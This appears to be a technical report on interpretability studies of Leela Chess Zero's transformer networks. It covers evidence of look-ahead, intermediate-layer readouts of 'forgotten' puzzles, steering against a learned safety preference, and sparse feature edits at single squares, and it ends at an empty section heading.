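In September 2024, the critic tested Leela on problems written by chess composers, which rarely resemble positions from games. The critic collected 193,704 problems from a German association, discarded those with invented rules and checked the solutions with Stockfish. This left 54,424 problems, of which the critic used the 1,895 that had only one winning move. Most of these (1,274) were mates in fewer than ten moves. By convention, "mate in two" counts only the winner's moves, so it is three moves long when both sides' moves are counted, as in this report.

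Leela found the first move in slightly more than half of the problems. It solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, although people and search programs usually find long mates harder. Its value head's estimates also did not seem to reflect the mates. The average estimated chance of winning was about 40% when Leela chose the right first move, whatever the length of the mate, and about 30% when it chose wrongly. If White was far behind in material, the average fell to zero even in problems Leela had solved.

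The critic concluded that deliberate calculation cannot account for a substantial part of Leela's strength, although look-ahead might occasionally contribute. The result on length supports this only weakly. As the critic noted, composers probably give short mates more surprising first moves because they have fewer later moves to be inventive with. Short problems could then be harder for Leela even if it looked ahead.

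The result on winning chances is harder to dismiss. Jenner suggested that the problems were so hard that Leela often found the first move only because it looked natural. His team had removed such cases from their own puzzles by discarding those a weak network could solve. The critic had considered a similar filter but expected the objection that it would select puzzles networks are bad at. Jenner agreed that look-ahead may account for only a small part of Leela's strength and that most of its parameters probably store knowledge and patterns, but he did not accept that the test had ruled anything out.

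Both drew conclusions about Leela's internal computation from its final output. Sandmann and colleagues instead examined the intermediate layers, including on puzzles that Leela gets wrong.

### Reading a policy from every layer

The method adapts the logit lens, a technique from research on language models. In its usual form, the logit lens takes a vector from the middle of a network and passes it straight to the output step, which shows what the network would predict if it stopped there. This doesn't work directly for Leela because its policy head was trained on vectors that have been through every layer's normalisation.

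Sandmann and colleagues therefore let the vectors continue through the remaining layers, but set everything those layers would add to zero. After the chosen layer, each remaining step becomes

h_new = γ · (h − mean(h)) / sd(h)

where h is one square's vector, sd is the standard deviation of its entries, and γ is a learned list of factors, one for each entry. The constant 2.34 from Leela's normal update has no effect here, because the division removes it. The policy head then turns the resulting 64 vectors into move probabilities in the usual way.

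The researchers also leave out the learned constants that the normalisations would add. Keeping them changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. The method has no trained parts of its own. Other versions of the lens train a small decoder to reproduce the network's final output, and this training would tend to hide disagreements between a middle layer and the last.

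Cruz numbers Leela's layers from 0 to 14, as do Jenner and colleagues. Sandmann and colleagues also start at 0, but they call the last layer "Full" or "Final" instead of 14 and add a readout from before the first layer, called "Input". So layer 13 is the second-to-last layer in all three studies.

To check that the intermediate policies make sense, Sandmann and colleagues had them play against each other. The input policy reached an Elo rating of 351. Ratings rose to 993 at layer 5 but only 1082 at layer 10, then climbed steeply to 1356 at layer 12, 1670 at layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. The ranking of moves also changes late. In positions from engine games, the ranking at a middle layer has little in common with the final one, and the two become similar only from about layer 12.

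A readout translates Leela's vectors but does not show a decision Leela made, because the later layers always run in normal use and the middle layers were not trained to produce a policy of their own. A low probability in a readout might mean only that the information is in a form the policy head cannot use yet.

### Forgotten puzzles

A forgotten puzzle is one in which the correct first move has the highest probability at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues collected them from the same 900,000 Lichess puzzles as the earlier study, using similar filters. The weak network had to give the first move a probability below 5% and the opponent's reply a probability above 70%. Leela also had to give each of the player's later moves more than 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so Leela would continue correctly after the first move even though it doesn't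 choose that move.

The filters left 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solves, a ratio of about 1 to 2.7. Forgotten puzzles are less common among ordinary puzzles. Leela solves 88.6% of a general set of 10,000, and the published percentages imply that about 450 of the failures are forgotten puzzles. The researchers also found forgotten puzzles in smaller Leela networks and in the copy that Jenner and colleagues had retrained.

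The table follows four of them through the later layers.

| Correct first move | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final | Leela's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1, mate in two | 59% | 88% | 31% | 6% | Queen to c8 (37%) |
| Rook takes g4, winning material | 88% | 87% | 61% | 12% | Rook to f1 (40%) |
| Queen takes c8, leading to mate | 43% | 62% | 54% | 29% | Queen takes a7 (64%) |
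| Queen takes b1, mate in two | 33% | 42% | 57% | 36.0% | Pawn to b5 (36.1%) |

In the first puzzle, Black can force mate by capturing on f1 with the queen, and every other move loses. Leela gives the capture a probability of 88% at layer 12 but ends up preferring a queen retreat. In the last puzzle, the two moves are only a tenth of a percentage point apart, so the same label covers both a near tie and a complete reversal.

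The definition also doesn't require the intermediate layer to have found the move by looking ahead. The capture on f1 already leads with 46% after layer 0, but the three moves ranked below it are also queen captures, so Leela seems to be favouring captures in general. The correct move is a capture in 78% of the forgotten puzzles, so an early layer could often rank it first just by favouring captures. Whether look-ahead contributes has to be tested separately.

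### The look-ahead tests on forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three of the earlier experiments. For patching, they had to change one of the rules for choosing a corrupted position. In the earlier study, the correct move's probability had to fall below 10%, but in many forgotten puzzles it is already close to that. Sandmann and colleagues instead required the move's log odds to fall by at least 1. They also excluded puzzles in which the squares they wanted to compare coincided, leaving 5,597 forgotten puzzles.

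The results resemble those for solved puzzles. In the middle and late layers, the third move's target has a much larger average effect than the other squares, and its effect shrinks after layer 11 as the first move's target becomes more important. This comparison favors the third move's target slightly more than the original did, because the researchers grouped it with the targets of any later moves and took the largest effect in the group.

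The effects are somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, as expected, because replacing a single square's vector has a smaller difference to transfer. The median final probability of the correct move is 16% in forgotten puzzles and 80% in solved ones. The corrupted position lowers the move's log odds by at least 3.5 in a typical solved puzzle, but may lower them by only 1 in a forgotten one.

The researchers also judged each puzzle individually, counting look-ahead as present if patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by a larger amount than 95% of the same patches on random squares. By this standard, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles they patched.

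They then tested L12H12, the head that often carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. Zeroing the attention entry that links those two squares lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles, about as often as in the original study. In 61.6% of them, it had a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together. In the puzzle with the mate after the capture on f1, zeroing the entry reduced the correct move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Two of the other heads that Cruz identified, L12H17 and L13H3, showed a similar pattern, while the two in layer 11 had no visible effect.

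These tests show that look-ahead affects the correct move's score, but they don't show that it made the move the top choice at an earlier layer. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still led at layer 13. They cut the connection in L12H12 and read out the policy at layer 13 again. The correct move lost its lead in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 entries instead. Cutting the matching connection in L13H3 as well raised the figure to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% in a control that cut the most heavily weighted other entry in each head.

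Some of these changes mean little, because the correct move often leads by only a small margin at layer 13. The controls account for this, and the gap between 44.4% and 7.5% is too wide for small margins to explain. Information can also take other routes between the squares, so look-ahead may be necessary in more puzzles than these changes indicate. Still, the correct move kept its lead without either connection in more than half of the puzzles, and simpler heuristics may have been enough to solve those.

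### What the probes add

The probes found the third move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. Leela may represent the line less clearly in forgotten puzzles, but these puzzles also seem to be harder to probe. The same probes were also more accurate on solved puzzles when applied to a network with random parameters, which has learned nothing about chess, so part of the 11-point gap must come from the puzzles. The forgotten set is also little more than a third the size of the solved set, so a probe trained on it has fewer examples.

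The probe receives the first move's target square as input, which is a bigger hint here than in solved puzzles. Leela chooses a different move, so the researchers have to supply the correct move's target. The 79% therefore measures how well the probe can find the continuation when given that square. It does not show that this line stands out from others Leela might represent. The patching results are better evidence because they measure an effect on the move's score without giving Leela the solution.

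### A late shift towards safe moves

If Leela represents the winning line, something else must lower the first move's score, and it may be related to the kind of move. In the general set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of those Leela solves. In the larger forgotten set, 77% of the correct moves give check, but Leela prefers a quiet move in 68% of the puzzles.

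In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last layer's attention step, so the feed-forward step that follows must be what removes it. That step processes each square separately, so its effect must depend on information already in each square's vector.

The correct move ranks first at layer 13 in only 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles. If both percentages describe the same set, the last attention step often returns the correct move to first place just before the feed-forward step displaces it again.

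To measure Leela's preferences, Sandmann and colleagues used the hand-written evaluation function of an older version of Stockfish. It gives separate scores for features such as the safety of each king and the threats each side is making. For every legal move, they calculated how much the move would change a feature, then averaged the changes using the move probabilities at each layer:

preference = Σ (probability of move × change in the feature)

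Suppose a layer gives 60% to a move that improves the player's king safety by 20 points and 40% to one that reduces it by 10. Its preference for king safety is then 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8 points.

Across 10,000 positions from engine games, the early and middle layers favour creating threats and exposing the opponent's king. The later layers put increasing weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. This makes sense in ordinary games, where most sacrifices lose material. Sandmann and colleagues call it a "safety prior", a general preference learned from typical positions, and suggest that it overrides the solution in positions where the sacrifice works.

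### Steering Leela against safe play

A late shift towards safety and a late loss of the correct move could occur together without one causing the other. To test for a causal link, Sandmann and colleagues changed Leela's preferences directly. For each feature and layer, they calculated the direction in which changing the vectors would most increase Leela's final preference for that feature. They averaged this direction over all squares and 10,000 game positions, so the puzzles played no part in it. Then they added the same vector to every square:

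h_new = h + α · L · v

Here v is the direction scaled to length 1, L is the average length of a square's vector at that layer, and α sets the strength. A negative α weakens the preference.

Reducing the influence of the opponent's threats at layer 13, with α = −0.5, worked best. It raised the share of the general puzzles that Leela solves from 88.6% to 92.4%, gaining 519 puzzles and losing 129 that Leela had solved before. The same intervention recovered 71.7% of the puzzles in the larger forgotten set. Random directions did much worse, even when the researchers tuned their strength in the same way.

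A simpler explanation is that the steering makes Leela more aggressive. Most puzzle solutions are forcing moves, so this could raise its score without recovering a solution it had already found. With steering, Leela also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, which suggests that the steering does more than stop late layers from overriding a correct move.

Two further analyses support the researchers' account. The researchers measured how closely each feature tracks captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves, and compared this with how well the feature works for steering. Features that track these moves more closely tend to work better. But three of the four safety features work better than this relation predicts, and the feature for the opponent's threats exceeds the prediction by the most.

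The other analysis examined steering at layer 2, which works almost as well as steering at layer 13. Steering seems to work mainly by weakening what the last layer does to the correct move. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that early steering recovered, the correct move's probability stayed close to normal through the middle layers, and about three-quarters of the gain in log odds appeared only in the last layer. If steering had worked by helping Leela find better solutions, that probability should have risen in the middle layers.

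This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but it does not show how the network implements that preference, and Sandmann and colleagues do not claim to know. The added vector is half as long as a typical square's vector and is applied to all 64 squares, so it may change many other things.

### What training would have asked for

Leela's training probably does not reward the moves it plays instead of the correct ones. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the search that sets the policy's training target might favor a safe move that keeps most of an advantage. They ran the search on each forgotten puzzle with the settings that had produced Leela's training data. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, and that move received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles.

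By the measure used in training, the layer 13 policy was closer than the final policy to the search's answer in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles but only 7.3% of solved ones. The last layer therefore makes the policy worse in most forgotten puzzles and improves it in most solved ones. The puzzle positions probably never appeared in training, so training didn't correct these particular mistakes.

The normal engine can recover because its search examines the position after each move. The next table shows how often it plays the correct first move when the policy comes from the last layer or from layer 13. The search budget is the number of positions the engine may examine.

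| Puzzles | Policy | Budget of 1 | 8 | 128 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | Final layer | 0% | 53.7% | 92.0% | 99.1% |
| Forgotten | Layer 13 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 94.8% | 99.3% |
| Solved | Final layer | 100% | 99.98% | over 99.99% | 100% |
| Solved | Layer 13 | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

With a budget of 1, the engine plays the policy's top move, so the 0% and 100% in that column follow from how the researchers defined the two sets. Removing the last layer's contribution would help in about 3,800 forgotten puzzles but hurt in about 5,500 solved ones, so it would not be a good general fix.

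### Missed mates as evidence

In 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line ends in mate, and about half of those are mates in two. Experiments inside the network show that Leela can represent the later moves of a line, use them to raise the first move's score, and still score another move higher. Leela's preference for the wrong move in these puzzles is therefore not enough to conclude that it failed to look ahead.

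The critic's argument also relied on the value head, which gave many winning positions a low chance of winning. Sandmann and colleagues found the same thing. Before the first move of a forgotten puzzle, the value head's estimated chance of winning averages 21.6%, and it is only 1.4% in the position with the mate after the capture on f1. The average rises to 75.6% after the correct move, so by then the value head usually rates the position as winning.

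Part of the reason is that the value head learns to predict game results, which depend on the moves Leela is likely to play as well as on the best move available. The value of a position should therefore be close to the average value of the positions that follow, weighted by Leela's move probabilities. In forgotten puzzles, this average gives a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the value head's 21.6%. Leela gives the correct move an average probability of only 16.9%, so even a nearly certain win after it would add little to the total.

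This may explain some of the low values in the composed problems too. If Leela gives the right move a probability of 40% and every other move loses, a winning chance of about 40% is consistent with its policy, even though a perfect player would be certain to win. In the puzzles that pass the look-ahead filters, Leela's average winning chance is 63.0% in those it solves and 21.6% in the forgotten ones, a much wider gap than in the composed problems, where the averages are about 40% and 30%. That fits Jenner's suggestion that Leela often guessed the first move of the composed problems, though the sets differ in too many ways to confirm it.

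These results do not rule out the critic's broader claim. A stored pattern that spans three moves could also appear in the middle layers, depend on the third move's target, and be outweighed at the end by a preference for safety. A player who has calculated a forced mate has no reason to weigh it against a general preference for safe moves, but in Leela the winning line can raise a move's score substantially and still be outweighed, so representing the line does not by itself determine which move Leela plays.

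## Changing what Leela holds at a single square

Sandmann and colleagues added the same vector to all 64 squares to recover forgotten puzzles. Lin and colleagues made much narrower changes in BT4, one of the newer Leela networks, adding or removing one fact at one square, such as the presence of a pawn on g2. In their main example, one of these edits makes BT4 less likely to play a mating move, and another has almost the same effect as taking a pawn off the board. But all these facts are about the current position. No published experiment appears to have added a representation of a chosen future move at one square and changed Leela's play as predicted.

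### Sparse features at squares

Patching replaces every number in a square's vector at once, so it can show that the square matters but not which of the many facts in the vector is responsible. To edit a single fact, researchers first have to find out how the vector represents it. Looking at individual numbers helps little, because networks tend to spread each fact over many numbers and use each number for many facts.

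Lin and colleagues therefore trained a sparse substitute for every attention and feed-forward step in BT4. Each substitute receives the original step's input and is trained to reproduce that step's output by combining a few entries from a large dictionary of "features". A feature has a fixed output vector and an activation at every square, which sets how much of that vector to add there. Each dictionary contains 16,384 features, of which at most 30 can be active at any one square.

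The substitute for a feed-forward step is called a transcoder. For a square whose vector is x as it enters the step, the transcoder computes

z = TopK(W_E x + b_E) and ŷ = W_D z + b_D

where TopK keeps the 30 largest activations and sets the others to zero, and ŷ approximates the output of the original step. The columns of W_D are the features' output vectors. Like the step it replaces, a transcoder handles each square separately.

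Attention features also have to take information from other squares. For these, the researchers used low-rank sparse attention, a method introduced in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025). It replaces the 32 attention heads of a layer with thousands of much simpler ones, each of which moves a single number between squares. The activation of such a feature at square i is

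z(i) = Σ A(i, j) · v(j), summed over all squares j

where A(i, j) is the attention entry with i as query and j as key, and v(j) is a number computed from the vector at j. Each term in the sum is the contribution of one square, so a researcher can trace a feature that is active at h7 back to, say, a bishop on d3.

To find out what a feature represents, the researchers looked at the squares where it was most active. They then tested some of their descriptions with rules that a program can check. Precision is the share of a feature's active squares that fit the rule, and recall is the share of squares fitting the rule where the feature is active.

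| Feature | Layer | Step | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player's own pawn | 0 | Feed-forward | 100% | 100% |
| Square an enemy rook covers along its rank | 0 | Attention | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Square within reach of the player's bishop | 8 | Attention | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Square where the player's queen or rook can mate | 13 | Feed-forward | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Target square of the network's top move | 14 | Feed-forward | 99.2% | 78.7% |

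Low recall often means a feature is narrower than its description. The rook feature is active on fewer than a quarter of the squares that fit its rule. The published rule also mentions an enemy knight, so the feature may respond mainly to knights that a rook protects. The rule for the mating feature requires only that the queen or rook can give check on the square, which is a looser condition than mate.

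The features are still much easier to interpret than the network's individual neurons. Three chess players rated, from 1 to 5, how consistently each feature or neuron responded to the same thing. The averages were 4.15 for feed-forward features, 3.73 for attention features and 2.05 for neurons. Monroe and colleagues trained a similar dictionary on Maia-3 and found many features for forks and pins that are most active on the squares involved, but did not report editing any.

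The substitutes are approximate, accounting for more than 60% of the variance in the output of every step. The attention substitutes do worst in the middle layers, where patching the third move's target square has its largest effect in T82. If BT4 works similarly, the dictionary is least complete in the layers that matter most for studying look-ahead.

This inaccuracy doesn't directly distort the edits, because Lin and colleagues make them in the original network. They use the dictionary only to choose what to add to a square's vector:

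h_new = h + α · a · w

Here w is the feature's output vector, a is its activation at the square, and α sets the strength of the edit. Setting α = −1 removes the feature's contribution, and α = −2 replaces it with an equally large contribution in the opposite direction. To copy a feature from one square to another, the researchers set its activation at the second square to the value it has at the first.

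### A missed mate in one

In the main example, White can give mate immediately by taking the h7 pawn with the queen on h3. The white bishop on d3 would protect the queen there. Black's rook on f7 would defend h7 along the rank, but Black's knight on g7 blocks it.

BT4 gives the mate a probability of only 28.8%. Its top move is to capture the knight on g7 with a pawn (35.8%), and a queen capture on d7 gets 26.1%. This kind of failure is rare, since BT4 solved 99.6% of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles without search.

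The researchers first tested whether BT4 uses the bishop's control of h7. They found three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that carry this information from d3 to h7. Zeroing the attention entries between the two squares in all three features lowered the probability of the mate from 28.75% to 23.35%, a fall of 0.28 in log odds. The effect may be small because other features carry the same information. Even these three have similar output vectors, with cosine similarities between 0.82 and 0.97, compared with an average of 0.17 for random pairs.

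When the researchers applied α = −2 to the three features, the probability fell to 0.7%, so the move depends heavily on the direction these features share. But an edit this strong does more than remove the bishop's influence, and the resulting vector may not resemble any that a real position would produce. The fall to 23.35% is a better measure of what these three connections contribute.

### Copying the rook's protection to h7

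The feature for squares covered by an enemy rook is active at g7 but not at h7, which is correct because the knight blocks the rook. Lin and colleagues activated it at h7 as strongly as at g7, without changing the board. The probability of the mate fell from 28.75% to 9.32%, a drop of 1.37 in log odds. BT4 behaved as if the rook could recapture on h7.

Changes in later features support this reading. A feature at h7 that the researchers describe as "opponent knight blocks rook protection" disappeared, as it should if the rook protects the square. A feature for queen checks supported along a diagonal also disappeared. However, the layer 13 feature that marks h7 as a mating square lost only 31.5% of its activation, so BT4 may have kept some evidence from other squares that the mate still works.

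The fall in probability is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the mating move lands on h7 and many kinds of disruption there could lower the move's score. Copying an unrelated feature to h7 at the same strength would be a useful control, but Lin and colleagues do not report one. If the rook feature responds mainly to protected knights, the edit may also have added misleading information about a knight on h7.

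The edit also has no simple counterpart among real positions. Taking the knight off g7 would let the rook defend h7, but it would also remove the piece that White's pawn was about to capture. The edit on g2 has a much clearer counterpart.

### Removing a pawn's feature at g2

White's own pawn on g2 plays no part in the mate, but when the researchers took it off the board, BT4 gave the mating move 91.7%. They then put the pawn back and removed only the own-pawn feature at g2, in layer 0. The results were almost the same:

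| Move | Original position | Pawn taken off the board | Pawn feature removed at g2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, mate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8% | 0.26% | 1.20% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.61% | 0.28% |

The match is a strong test because BT4's response to the altered board gives a detailed prediction that does not depend on how anyone interprets the feature. If the feature carries the information BT4 uses about the pawn, removing the feature should reproduce BT4's response to a board without the pawn, even if that response looks odd to a chess player. One move was predicted to become dominant and two others to almost vanish, and all three probabilities came within about a percentage point of the predicted values. General damage would be unlikely to produce this match, and it would usually make the right move less likely.

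The edit raised the mating move's own score from 2.04 to 3.53, compared with 3.59 on the altered board, so the result also doesn't come only from competition in the softmax. The scores of the two rival moves fell by 3 to 5 in both cases.

Earlier work on other networks used similar tests. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) edited the internal board representation of Othello-GPT, a network trained on sequences of Othello moves, and compared the resulting move scores with those from a game that had really reached the edited position. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) used a looser test on 5,000 chess positions. It deleted a piece from the network's internal board and checked whether the network's next moves were legal without that piece. An edit can pass this test even if those moves are quite different from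 the ones the network would make if the piece were really missing.

Those networks have to infer the position from the moves of the game, whereas BT4 receives it as input. The edit at g2 doesn't change that input, and BT4 mixes information about the whole board into every square's first vector, so the other 63 squares still start with some trace of the pawn. Even so, removing one feature at g2 was nearly enough, which suggests that BT4 gets most of the information it uses about this pawn from the pawn's own square.

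However, the own-pawn feature is in the first layer and repeats a fact already in the input, so this edit is only weak evidence of how easily researchers could edit something BT4 has to compute, such as a later move. The match also comes from a single position. Lin and colleagues do not report how closely such edits match the altered board on average, or what happens when they remove other features at g2.

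### Why the pawn mattered

The researchers' explanation of the edit is also less convincing than its effect. They argue that the pawn on g2 makes the queen and king seem secure, so BT4 plays too cautiously to take the mate. The pawn does protect the queen on h3. When they removed the pawn's feature, a feature at h3 for queen exchanges lost 37% of its activation. This second feature tends to be stronger when the player's queen is protected (a correlation of 0.52). After the edit, BT4 might therefore have represented the queen as unprotected and favored moving it.

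To test this, the researchers steered the exchange feature with α = −2. This raised the probability of the mate by 3.62 percentage points, while removing the pawn feature had raised it by about 62. It also raised the probability of the queen capture on d7 by 2.03 points, whereas removing the pawn feature had almost eliminated that move. The exchange feature can therefore explain only a small part of the result.

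Another feature marks squares where an enemy rook or queen may soon give check. After the edit on g2, this feature turned off there and became active on g7. Lin and colleagues suggest that this made the pawn capture on g7 look dangerous. When they copied the feature to g7 in the original position, the capture's probability fell only from 35.78% to 32.58%, whereas removing the pawn feature had reduced it to 1.20%. Most of the steps linking the pawn to the choice of move are still unknown.

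The proposed caution resembles the preference for safe moves that Sandmann and colleagues found in T82. But BT4's top choice in this position is a capture with check, so it does not fit the usual pattern of a quiet move replacing a forcing one.

### Influence on a move's own squares

In the main example, the two edits with the largest effects were at the mating move's target square and at a square that plays no part in the move. To see where influence usually lies, Lin and colleagues removed features one at a time in 1,000 random positions and measured the change in the probability of the top move. For each square p, they added up the sizes of these changes, whether positive or negative, to get a total W(p). The move-square contribution ratio is the share that belongs to the move's own two squares:

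ratio = [W(source) + W(target)] / Σ W(p), summed over all squares p

If influence were spread evenly over the board, the ratio would be 2/64, or about 3%. In BT4 the ratio rises with depth and is close to 1 by layer 14. A related measure, the entropy of influence across squares, falls with depth, so the information that matters for the move is concentrated on fewer squares in later layers.

The value near 1 in the last layer is largely due to the policy head, which scores a move from its source and target squares. The gradual rise before that is more informative, because the design does not determine in which layer the information must reach those squares. The rise is consistent with the results for T82, where the first move's target square matters most only in the late layers.

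The ratio cannot show whether the squares of later moves matter in the middle layers, because it combines all 62 other squares. It also uses random positions, most of which have no forced line. Calculating the share for the third move's target square in tactical puzzles would directly test whether the main finding of Jenner and colleagues holds in BT4, but Lin and colleagues did not do this.

The researchers compared the features behind BT4's top two moves. For each move, they took the 100 features with the largest influence, then divided the number of features in both sets by the number in either. The average overlap was 7.05%, or about 13 shared features, compared with 0.17% expected by chance.

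| Positions | Average overlap | Approximate number shared |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| Top move leads by at least 80 points | 1.63% | 3 |
| Top two moves within 20 points | 8.39% | 15 |
| Top two moves start on the same square | 13.7% | 24 |

Part of this separation may reflect where the moves take place. With 30 active features per square in each of 30 dictionaries, a position's 64 squares have up to 57,600 activations, and 100 is 0.17% of that. This suggests that the researchers counted the same feature at two squares as two different features. If so, BT4 could apply identical features to both moves, each at that move's own squares, and the overlap would still be low. The higher figure for moves that start on the same square is consistent with this.

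The researchers also measured how much removing an earlier feature changes later ones. In positions with a clear top move, the removal changed a later feature by 67.1% on average when both features belonged to the same move, and by 1.8% when they belonged to different moves. This supports the view that BT4 mostly evaluates its candidate moves in parallel. There is no sign here that BT4 compares them before the softmax, though weak connections between different moves' features could still matter.

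### Present facts and future moves

The pawn on g2, the bishop's control of h7 and the rook's coverage all concern the present board, even though the copied rook feature was false. Editing a future move would mean changing something like "a rook will give mate on h4" and testing whether BT4 then chose a first move that prepares for it.

Lin and colleagues come closest in an appendix, where they examine a position that is won, like the example puzzle, by the knight sacrifice on g6 and the rook's mate on h4. They found that the features influencing the knight move include some at g6 that represent the black pawn's ability to capture there and a group at h4 that represents an attack by the rook. Attention features in the last layer carry information from h4 to g6.

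This result supports Jenner and colleagues' finding with a different network and method. The procedure ranked all active features by their influence on the knight move, so nobody had to decide in advance that h4 was important. The procedure also gives a better idea of what the vector at h4 contains, since patching could show only that something there mattered. The features Lin and colleagues highlight carry the information in the last layer, whereas L12H12 in T82 carries it two layers earlier.

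The researchers only removed information, setting one feature's contribution to zero at a time and measuring the change in the knight move's probability and in later features. They did not copy the rook-attack features to another square or add them to a position where the mate does not work. They also do not report how far the knight move's probability falls when all the features at h4 are removed together.

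In another case in the appendix, the opponent's queen and rook threaten mate on h7, and BT4 moves a knight to defend the square. A feature in layer 13 marks h7 as a square the knight can defend, and one in layer 14 carries this information to the knight's target square. The threatened mate would be the second move, so the case suggests that BT4 can use information stored at the square of an opponent's move. Patching did not find this effect in T82. But this is a single example, and the researchers again only removed features.

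The experiments on T82 have the same limitation. In positions with two good lines, Cruz's patches only suppressed one of Leela's existing plans in favour of another. Jenner told Filan that his team had no result in which probe vectors steered Leela to a different move.

One simple test would reverse the usual patching. In the example puzzle, a pawn on h6 spoils the mate, and Leela gives the knight move a probability of less than 10%. An experimenter could take the vector at h4 from the original position, where the mate works, and put it into the run with the pawn on h6. If the knight move became much more likely, and vectors from other squares had no such effect, the information at h4 would be enough to make Leela play for a mate that doesn't work. Jenner and colleagues, Cruz, and Sandmann and colleagues all patched in the opposite direction, which tests whether the information is necessary.

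A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the other squares would still reflect the pawn on h6 and later layers might use them to correct the edit, as BT4 may partly have done at h7. A more convincing experiment would be to copy the rook-attack features to a different square, predict which new first move should follow, and compare the result with a real board where that attack exists. Researchers have made edits closer to this one in networks that keep their plans on convolutional maps, where they can change a goal or a planned path directly.

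## Square tokens and convolutional maps compared

Square tokens and convolutional maps both hold one list of numbers for each square of the board, but the two designs move information between squares differently. Leela Chess Zero has used both, and its transformers play much better than its convolutional networks of the same size. No published study appears to have tested whether the convolutional networks also represent future moves at the squares involved.

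### The same array

T82 has 64 vectors, one for each square, with 768 numbers in each. The first numbers of all 64 vectors form an 8 × 8 grid, as do the second numbers, and so on, which makes 768 grids. A convolutional network stores its information as grids of this kind, called maps or channels. The AlphaZero network that McGrath and colleagues probed in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) has 256 maps after each of its 20 layers, which is equivalent to 64 vectors of 256 numbers.

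Experimenters can therefore patch either kind of network by row or by column. The experiments on T82 replaced single rows, such as the one for h4, whereas replacing a column would change one number at every square.

Later layers can also treat the convolutional maps as tokens. Monroe and colleagues describe an earlier network for predicting human moves, Maia-2, that runs attention on top of convolutional layers and uses the 64 maps as its tokens. Each token covers the whole board, so h4 has no token of its own.

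### One step of each design

Let h(i) be the vector at square i. A convolution with a 3 × 3 kernel computes

new(i) = Σ W(δ) h(i + δ) + b, summed over nine shifts δ

The nine shifts lead to the square itself and its eight neighbours. Each shift has its own learned matrix W(δ), and neighbours beyond the edge of the board count as zero. An attention step computes

new(i) = Σ A_m(i, j) W_m h(j) + b, summed over all heads m and all 64 squares j

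where A_m(i, j) is the attention entry of head m with i as query and j as key, and W_m is a learned matrix for that head.

One convolution moves information as far as a king moves in one turn, while one attention step can move it between any two squares. Information needs seven convolutions to get from h8 to a1. In the example puzzle, it needs two to get from h4 to g6 and four to get from h4 to h8.

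Leela's convolutional networks have far more layers than they need to cover these distances. Leela Chess Zero describes an input convolution followed by blocks of two convolutions each, so information about h8 can reach a1 after three blocks. But the squares in between have to relay it, which takes up layers and space in their vectors. The developers report that these networks struggled with ideas involving distant squares, such as several pieces lined up on one file.

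Relaying information one square at a time does suit a rook's attack, which can travel along a rank and stop at the first piece in the way. Attention connects distant squares directly, so the network has to account for blocking pieces by other means. It can also connect the wrong squares. Leela Chess Zero's developers found a head in layer 10 of BT4 that usually picks out the enemy pieces able to move to the query square. In one position, it connected f6 to a black knight on d4, which cannot move there. The developers think the head looks for the right types of piece at a knight's, bishop's or rook's distance, without checking that the distance matches the piece.

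The designs also mix information differently. The matrices W(δ) stay the same for every position, whereas attention entries depend on the position. The entry that connects h4 to g6 can be close to zero in one position and the largest in its head in another. *Transformers in Vision* (2021), a survey, describes this dependence on the input as the main difference between self-attention and convolution.

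Leela's convolutional networks use squeeze-and-excitation as a partial substitute for attention. At the end of each block, it averages every map over the 64 squares and uses the averages to compute two numbers for each map. It multiplies the whole map by one number and adds the other. This spreads information across the board in one step and depends on the position, but it treats every square alike. If a map marks rook attacks, its average might show that there are many, but not that one is on h4.

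### Nine heads for one convolution

An attention layer can reproduce a convolution exactly if it has enough heads. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019), in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, proved this by giving each of the nine shifts its own head. A head assigned to the shift Δ scores a key square at shift δ from the query as

score = −α ‖δ − Δ‖²

The score is highest, at zero, when δ equals Δ. With α = 10, a square one step away from the one at Δ gets only about 0.005% as much weight, and a larger α reduces this further. The head then takes information from a single neighbour, and its matrix W_m serves as W(Δ). *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* (2021) proves that at least nine heads are needed to perform every 3 × 3 convolution.

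T82 has 24 heads in each layer, but each head carries only 32 numbers. By the theorem, nine heads could reproduce a convolution with 32 output maps, but Leela's convolutional networks use far more maps than that.

Whether a network learns to do this depends on the task. Cordonnier and colleagues trained six attention layers with nine heads each to classify small images. Heads in the first layers learned to attend to a grid of pixels around the query, much like a convolution, and heads in deeper layers attended to pixels further away. Heads trained on chess instead attend along the moves of the pieces, and Monroe and Chalmers found that the distance between two squares has little effect on the attention between them. Chess training therefore seems to favour connections that a single 3 × 3 convolution cannot make.

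### One rule for every square

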